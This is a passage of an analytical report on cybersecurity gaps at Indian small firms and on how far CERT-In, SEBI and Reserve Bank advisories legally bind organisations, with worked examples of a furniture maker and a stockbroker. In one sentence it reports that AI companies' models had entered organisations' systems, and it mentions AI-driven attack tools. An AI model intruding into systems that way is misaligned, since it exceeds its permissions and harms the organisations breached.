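CiOL's *Startups, MSMEs Face Cyber Skills Gaps* reports on a survey by ISACA, a professional association that sells security training and certificates. Among Indian respondents, 42% considered their budgets underfunded, compared with 53% worldwide, and 65% expected an increase. Filling an entry-level position took three to six months, according to 38% of respondents. Firms that recruit security specialists are probably not typical MSMEs.

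JumpCloud, which sells software for managing devices and logins, is more optimistic. DT Next's *Indian SMEs better prepared for cyber attacks, AI adoption* reports JumpCloud's finding that budgets had risen at 92% of small and medium firms in India. That figure would include a firm that raised its budget from ₹10,000 to ₹11,000, so it is poor evidence of preparedness. JumpCloud also benefits if customers believe their competitors are spending more.

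Fundamatics' *MSMEs are vulnerable to cyber threats* describes relevant research on MSMEs, but it covered only 82 senior managers. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *78% of Indian MSMEs Prioritize Operational Efficiency Over Expansion*, from the market research company CMR, describes a June 2026 finding that budget constraints, skills gaps and security concerns were slowing firms' adoption of new technology. This supports Joshi's general point about money and skills, but it can't be used to estimate how many small firms use MFA or have a working backup.

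Kumar writes that close to 46% of incidents affected enterprises with fewer than 1,000 employees, and later gives about the same figure for breaches worldwide. Nearly all firms are that small, so if they account for less than half of incidents, the average small firm suffers fewer than the average large one.

### A firm with 20 employees

Suppose a furniture maker with 20 employees uses cloud email, an accounting package and an online shop. One employee who is comfortable with computers could complete the following steps in a day without buying anything, if the firm has a spare disk. The times are rough guesses.

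| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Turn on MFA for 20 email accounts, the accounting package and the shop's administrator login | 200 |
| Turn on automatic updates on 20 computers | 100 |
| Close former employees' accounts and remove unnecessary administrator rights | 60 |
| Copy the accounts and orders to a spare disk, then unplug it | 60 |
| Explain to staff how to check a change of bank details | 30 |
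| Total | 450 |

The last step protects against a fraud that CERT-In has since seen in India. A critical notice of 20 November 2026 on CERT-In's *Advisories* page describes attackers who changed business records or approval relationships and then stole money through the normal payment process. An intruder in the furniture maker's accounting package could replace the timber supplier's account number with their own. The owner would then approve a genuine invoice, and the money would go to the intruder. Before paying into a new account, an employee should ring the supplier on a number the firm already had.

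CERT-In tells firms to use licensed software so that they receive regular updates. A firm with pirated copies would have to replace them first. An update might also stop the accounting package from working, so the employee should make the backup before turning on updates.

How much paid help the firm needs depends largely on how it runs its online shop. If it uses a hosted platform, the platform's operator installs the patches. If it runs its own shop software on a rented server, someone must update the software and its plug-ins and check that customers can still pay. The firm would need a contractor on call to do this within 24 hours on a weekend, and moving to a hosted platform may be cheaper. The firm would also have to pay for monitoring at night, the yearly vulnerability assessment and possibly storing its logs for 180 days.

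The firm cannot follow some of the advice even if it has money to spend. It cannot fix a flaw in its accounting software and must wait for the vendor's patch. The 15 controls include holding all suppliers to the MSME's own security standards, but a large email provider will not let a customer with 20 accounts inspect its systems. The furniture maker can only compare providers' published security features and choose the better provider. It will also struggle to separate financial duties if it has only one bookkeeper, though the owner can at least approve each payment.

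### Who pays, and who does the work

A list may change little at a firm with nobody to carry it out. Joshi suggests that the government consider targeted incentives or a cyber resilience fund for MSMEs. The Press Information Bureau's *From Enterprise to Empowerment* (2026) describes more than a dozen support schemes for needs such as loans, skills and manufacturing quality, but none specifically for cybersecurity.

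Small businesses can get some free help. *Why Cybersecurity*, a guide for MSMEs, mentions the government's Cyber Surakshit Bharat training programme and CERT-In's alerts. Firms can also sign up with CERT-In's Cyber Swachhta Kendra for warnings about malware infections. Someone at the firm still has to attend the training and act on the warnings.

The government's large-scale cybersecurity exercises have limited reach. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) reports that they had 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. Even if all 345 were MSMEs, they would be only one in about 265,000 registered firms.

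Software suppliers can reach far more firms by making their products secure by default. If an email provider requires MFA on every account, all its customers are protected without having to read an advisory. For a firm with four employees, this probably helps more than any list of recommendations. In its June guidelines, CERT-In already asks software and hardware makers to supply patches faster. But new defaults do not help firms that use products their makers no longer support, and some suppliers charge extra for security features such as detailed logs.

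Firms can also share the cost of specialists. If four analysts together cost ₹200,000 a month (an illustrative figure), 100 firms could hire them for ₹2,000 each, but each firm would get an average of only 100 minutes of analyst time a week. The analysts would have to rely heavily on automatic alerts, and an attack on ten customers at once could overwhelm them. The government already gives grants for common facility centres, where small manufacturers share equipment they could not afford alone. It could fund shared security monitoring in the same way.

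Sharing a provider creates a new danger, because an intruder who takes over its administrator accounts may be able to enter every customer's systems. Joshi warns that one failure at a major technology provider can disable thousands of organisations that depend on it. In its November notice, CERT-In reported AI-driven attack tools aimed at technology and other service providers, as well as enterprises, government bodies and universities.

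Using a provider can still be the better choice. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year, and a shared provider reduces this to 4%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that an intruder gets into the provider and, through it, into all 100 firms. The expected number of break-ins falls from ten a year to about five, but a single intrusion can now reach every firm at once.

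A small firm can reduce this risk when it signs the contract by insisting that the provider's technicians use MFA and have access only to the systems they look after. It can also ask how quickly the provider would tell customers if its own systems were breached. The Australian guidance links to a list of questions to ask providers. The firm should also keep one backup that the provider cannot reach or delete, such as the furniture maker's unplugged disk.

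## How far the advice binds organisations

Ignoring the April advisory is not an offence for any firm. But the advisory refers to two duties, incident reporting and log keeping, that CERT-In made binding in 2022. Firms under a financial regulator may have further duties that resemble the rest of the advice.

### Advisories and directions

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act gives CERT-In separate powers to advise and to give directions. Sub-section (4), as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 70B in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, lists issuing "guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and whitepapers" among the agency's functions, but does not oblige anyone to follow them. Sub-section (6) lets CERT-In demand information from, and give directions to, companies, data centres, service providers, intermediaries (businesses such as social networks that carry other people's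 content) and "any other person".

Disobeying a direction is a crime under sub-section (7), punishable by up to one year in prison, a fine of up to ₹10 million, or both. Indian Kanoon's copy still shows the old maximum fine of ₹100,000. A 2023 law raised it from 30 November that year, according to the IT ministry (MeitY) memorandum *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). A 2026 law softened penalties in dozens of Acts, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the Information Technology Act among them. TaxGuru also says the 2023 law increases fines every three years by 10% of the minimum amount. Sub-section (7) sets no minimum, so the ₹10 million limit should still apply.

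Section 45 of the Act also sets a general penalty for breaking rules, regulations, directions or orders that have no penalty of their own. An advisory is none of these, so a firm that takes a month to install a patch that CERT-In advised installing within 24 hours faces no penalty under the Act for the delay. The firm would risk prosecution if CERT-In had put the same instruction in a direction. The advisory's "high" severity rating does not change its legal effect.

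Under sub-section (8), a court may take up such a prosecution only if an officer authorised by CERT-In makes a complaint, so a customer who lost money in a breach cannot start one.

### The duties in force since 2022

CERT-In issued binding orders on 28 April 2022 in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (the 2022 Directions), which took effect 60 days later. They apply to companies, service providers, intermediaries, data centres and government organisations, with no exemption for small firms.

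An organisation must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or hearing about it from someone else. The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* points out that a firm which notices nothing has no deadline, and argues that auditors should therefore test detection first. The organisations whose systems AI companies' models had entered by October 2026 did have a deadline, six hours from when someone told them.

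The Directions list 20 types of reportable incident, including data breaches, unauthorised access, phishing, attacks on payment systems and targeted scanning of critical networks. AI agents can carry out such scanning all day at little cost. Verma (2026) observes in the CyberPeace article *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* that the law often assumes identifiable breaches and reportable events, and that continuous probing complicates this. If a stock exchange detected 200 targeted scans in a day and treated each as a separate incident, it would have 200 six-hour reporting deadlines. Sending a combined report would be sensible, but the Directions do not mention this option.

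Organisations must also keep the logs of all their computer systems within India for a rolling 180 days, and give them to CERT-In when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders it. That period may be too short if an intruder goes unnoticed for months. If someone breaks in on 1 January and the firm finds out on 1 August, 212 days later, it may lawfully have deleted the logs of the first 32 days, including those of the break-in.

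The April advisory asks organisations to report "suspicious activity", which is broader than the 20 incident types listed in the 2022 Directions, so some of that reporting remains voluntary. The Directions have no counterpart to the advisory's advice on patching, MFA and network segmentation.

CERT-In can still make some of that advice compulsory for a particular firm. The Directions require companies to take protective or preventive action when CERT-In orders it, by the deadline it sets. For example, CERT-In could order a company to patch a particular server by the next morning, and the company would risk prosecution if it refused.

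### The argument that advisories become benchmarks

The law firm Khaitan & Co argues that advice and obligation are already becoming less distinct. It says that regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as "de facto compliance benchmarks", and that CERT-In has previously required organisations to show that they followed relevant ones. It concludes that the April advisory sets a new standard of care, so after a breach the authorities will also ask how well the organisation had prepared.

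The law firm does not name a case in which CERT-In made this demand, so the central claim lacks evidence that others can check. Such exchanges may well be confidential.

Court decisions provide little support either. The most likely route is a claim for compensation against a company that negligently failed to maintain "reasonable security practices" for sensitive personal data. Verma expects the advisory to influence what counts as reasonable. This is plausible, because a company breached after April 2026 would struggle to argue that it had not been warned to patch quickly. But *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Mandal and Rishikaa, 2025) describes orders in such cases as infrequent, with compensation ranging from ₹50,000 to ₹13 million. Indian Kanoon, a legal database, lists only two documents that cite section 70B. The count may be incomplete, but it suggests that judges have had few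 chances to decide how much weight an advisory carries.

A company could also reply that hardly anyone meets the benchmark, since the median in Verizon's data is 43 days. An adjudicator who compared the company with its competitors might find a ten-day delay better than average, but one who relied on CERT-In's advice would find it far too long.

Audits are better evidence for Khaitan & Co's view. Firms regulated by SEBI or the Reserve Bank must have their security audited by a company on CERT-In's approved list, as Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* explains. Those auditors work under guidelines CERT-In issued in July 2025. An auditor could record a month-old critical flaw as a failing and cite the April advisory as the standard. The firm would then have to fix the flaw or explain itself to its regulator, even though the advisory does not bind it directly.

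Sources disagree about how far this reaches beyond the regulated sectors. *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies* (Aryan, 2025) reported that the July 2025 guidelines required every public or private organisation with digital systems to have an outside audit each year and to use MFA for remote access. Mondaq reads them as applying only to organisations that must have an audit under other rules or choose to have one. Five weeks after issuing the guidelines, CERT-In told MSMEs only that they "may" have a yearly audit, which fits the narrower reading.

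A contract can make CERT-In's advice binding between two companies, whether or not the advice is itself legally binding. If a bank's contract requires its payment supplier to install critical patches within 24 hours, a supplier that takes a week can owe the bank damages. The Blueprint recommends contractual controls on suppliers, so such clauses may become more common.

### The draft rules for intermediaries

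Khaitan & Co also rely on draft amendments to the rules for intermediaries, which the IT ministry published on 30 March 2026. Mondaq's *What India’s Draft Second Amendment To The IT Rules, 2026 Means* describes a new rule 3(4), under which intermediaries would have to comply with any advisory, guideline or similar document from the ministry that concerns their duties under Part II of the rules. An intermediary that refused could lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what its users post.

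The draft would do little to make the April advisory binding. It covers only intermediaries, so it leaves out organisations such as factories and hospitals. A separate note by Khaitan & Co (2026) describes the clause as covering documents that the ministry issues on implementing these rules. Part II is mainly about online content, but it also requires intermediaries to secure their systems and report incidents to CERT-In. A ministry advisory on patching might therefore qualify. It is less clear that a CERT-In advisory would, even though CERT-In is part of the ministry.

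The proposal counts somewhat against the benchmark argument, because the ministry would have had less need for a new rule if advisories had already been binding in practice. Before the proposal, platforms could contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

The draft had not become law by late August. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) cited an unnamed official on 22 August as saying that the ministry might bring the compliance clause into force separately from the rest.

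### SEBI's circular of 5 May

Nine days after CERT-In's April advisory, the securities regulator, SEBI, went further. Its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) is attached to a circular, which SEBI normally uses to give instructions to the market. The advisory applies to nearly every type of firm SEBI supervises, from stock exchanges and mutual funds to stockbrokers and investment advisers. SEBI issued it under section 11(1) of the SEBI Act, 1992, which makes the regulator responsible for protecting investors and regulating the market.

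In the circular, SEBI tells these firms to install the latest patches "on immediate basis", keep an inventory of their APIs, and examine even low-priority security alerts. Eligible firms that have not yet joined the Market SOC, a 24-hour monitoring centre that India's two main stock exchanges run, must "expedite" joining. SEBI set no deadline in hours or days for any of this and did not mention a penalty in the circular.

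SEBI also set up a task force named cyber-suraksha.ai, with representatives from exchanges, other large market institutions and regulated firms. The task force is meant to develop a common response to AI-related risks, share information about threats, report serious incidents quickly and review the security of outside software suppliers. SEBI passes some of CERT-In's advisories on to the market through a portal of the same name. By November the portal listed the October advisory on AI agents and the one on Crafty Falcon, but not the April advisory.

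Lawyers disagree about whether SEBI's circular created new duties. Dalvi (2026), in *Fortifying the Digital Frontier*, argues that it is "not merely advisory" because SEBI used its statutory powers, and tells firms to treat every measure as enforceable. Finsec Law Advisors' *SEBI Advisory on AI-Driven Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the circular a refresher on existing obligations under SEBI's Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework of 2024, and adds that nobody yet knows how SEBI will use it in inspections or enforcement.

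Dalvi shows that SEBI had the authority to issue the circular, but not every line in it is an order. Firms "shall" take some measures, but they "can" or "may" consider others. The instruction to patch immediately is among the firmer ones. If Finsec Law Advisors are right, a firm that ignores that instruction may be breaking the older framework anyway, and SEBI would not need to rely on the circular.

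SEBI can punish firms without a criminal trial. When it issued the circular, section 15HB of the SEBI Act allowed fines of ₹100,000 to ₹10 million for disobeying SEBI's directions where no other penalty applied. A broker could still argue that the annexure is not a direction, because SEBI calls it an advisory.

Other market bodies pass such instructions on to their members. Two days after SEBI's circular, National Commodity Clearing Limited, which settles commodity trades, issued its own circular asking members to take note of the advisory. Dalvi calls the result substantive compliance obligations, though the clearing house's request is mild.

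### The Reserve Bank, the Blueprint and the audit guidelines

The Reserve Bank of India addressed its advisory to the financial institutions it regulates. According to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards (AI-ACT&RS)*, the advisory aims to strengthen existing systems against AI-assisted attacks and to limit how the institutions use AI themselves. It covers patching, monitoring, protection against impersonation, what AI agents may access, and the audits AI systems need.

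In its summary, KPMG writes that institutions "must" look for gaps in their defences and fix them, but it gives no deadline or penalty. The Banking Regulation Act lets the Reserve Bank issue binding directions to banks and fine those that disobey. Even if the advisory is not such a direction, a bank would be unwise to ignore it, because the Reserve Bank also inspects banks and can ask how they responded.

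CERT-In's Blueprint has no more legal force than the April advisory. Khaitan & Co's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2026) calls it non-binding but says it indicates what regulators will expect. JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) describes it as guidance that sets a detailed operational benchmark.

The AI audit guidelines of 4 November 2026 bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that they do not state a legal basis, a start date or a consequence for organisations that ignore them. The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) advises companies to distinguish the guidelines from CERT-In's directions.

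| Document | Addressed to | Main deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Directions | Companies, service providers, intermediaries, data centres, government organisations | 6 hours to report an incident | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to ₹10 million, or both |
| SEBI circular | Firms in the securities market | "Immediate" patching | None in the circular; SEBI's general penalties may apply |
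| Reserve Bank advisory | Regulated financial institutions | None in KPMG's summary | None in KPMG's summary; the bank's general powers may apply |
| AI audit guidelines | Organisations that build or use AI; binding only on approved auditors | No start date | None stated |
| Blueprint | Organisations | 12 hours to 5 days, depending on the flaw | None |
| April advisory | Organisations, MSMEs, individuals | 24 hours for critical patches | None |

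### A stockbroker that patches too late

Suppose a software maker releases a patch for a critical flaw in a stockbroker's trading website on 1 June 2026, and the broker does not install it. On 11 June, an intruder uses the flaw, which nobody is known to have exploited before, to copy customers' bank details. An analyst at the broker notices the breach at 9 a.m. on 12 June. The broker reports it to CERT-In at 1 p.m. that day and hands over 180 days of logs.

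| Rule or advice | What the broker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Directions: report within 6 hours | Reported after 4 hours | Duty met |
| 2022 Directions: keep logs for 180 days | Kept them | Duty met |
| SEBI circular: patch immediately | Left the flaw open for 10 days | Probably a broken duty, though the broker could contest it |
| April advisory: patch within 24 hours | Left the flaw open for 10 days | Advice ignored |
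| Blueprint: patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 1 day | Did none of these for 10 days | Advice ignored |

The broker has committed no offence under section 70B, even though its ten-day delay in installing the patch let the intruder in. It would have broken a binding direction if it had kept only 90 days of logs, or if the analyst had waited until 9 p.m. to send the report, six hours past the deadline. Late reporting can be punished with prison. The delay in patching could have been too if CERT-In had ordered this broker on 2 June to install the patch by the next day.

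In a dispute with SEBI, the broker might cite another part of the same circular, which says that any system change, however minor, should go through full documentation, impact analysis, review and "rigorous testing". The broker could argue that it spent the ten days doing this. Test records from each day would support that defence, but it would be hard to sustain if the broker had never opened the software maker's notice.

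A temporary block might not satisfy SEBI either. If the broker had added a firewall rule on 2 June that stopped the known exploit, it would have met the Blueprint's one-day target by mitigating the flaw. But SEBI's circular suggests such virtual patching only when no patch is available, and a patch was available in this case.

The broker's customers could claim compensation for their losses if its security was negligent. A government-appointed adjudicating officer hears claims of up to ₹50 million, and larger ones go to court. The customers could use the April advisory as evidence that the broker knew of the danger, which is the most realistic way the advisory could cost the broker money. They would still have to show that the delay in patching caused their loss, so the missing patch would be irrelevant if the intruder had used a stolen password.

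The broker may have to file more than one report, because SEBI has its own incident reporting portal. Khaitan & Co note that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 will add duties on personal data breaches once its core provisions are in force.

### Whether CERT-In should issue binding deadlines

Supporters of binding deadlines can argue that voluntary advice has achieved little. In October CERT-In found Indian firms still open to attack through the gaps it had warned about in 2025. Industry representatives told Mint, for an article on the AI audit guidelines, that non-binding guidelines generally have little effect.

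Another argument for penalties is that a broker saves staff time by delaying a patch, while its customers and the firms connected to it bear part of the losses from a breach. SEBI cited the danger of such cascading damage as a reason for coordinated action. A penalty would make the broker take those losses into account. A single binding deadline would also be clearer than the present mixture of 24 hours, 12 hours to 5 days, and "immediate".

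CERT-In's experience with the six-hour rule shows that a binding deadline does not guarantee compliance. By early 2023, only 15 entities had reported incidents on time, according to right-to-information replies cited by The Quint. CERT-In said it had no data on overall compliance, so it is unclear what share of reportable incidents those 15 represent. The government exempted the agency from the right-to-information law in November 2023, which makes progress since then hard to check. Weak enforcement may be to blame rather than the deadline itself, but an agency that did not measure compliance with its reporting rule would find it even harder to check patches on millions of machines.

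A patching deadline could also discourage reporting. Under a binding 24-hour rule, the stockbroker's report on 12 June would have been evidence that it had missed the deadline by nine days. Its managers might have preferred to say nothing. CERT-In could reduce this problem by promising not to prosecute firms for late patching that they disclose in a prompt report.

The punishment is also a poor fit. Section 70B provides only for criminal prosecution, and a prison sentence would be excessive for a technician who delayed a patch because it had crashed the test server. Parliament has been replacing criminal penalties for minor regulatory failures with civil ones in many other laws.

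The digital-rights group SFLC.in opposed the draft rule for intermediaries partly because advisories, unlike formal rules under the Information Technology Act, do not go before Parliament for 30 days. The same objection would apply if CERT-In issued a direction imposing a patching deadline on the whole economy. The agency could publish a draft and invite comments, but that would not replace parliamentary review.

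A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only flaws that attackers are known to be using, on internet-facing systems, at firms that already have a regulator. The deadline should run from a published time, firms should be allowed to use a temporary block or disconnection in place of a patch, and breaches should carry a civil fine. SEBI and the Reserve Bank are better placed than CERT-In to enforce such a rule because they already inspect these firms and can fine them. SEBI could begin by replacing "on immediate basis" with a number of hours.
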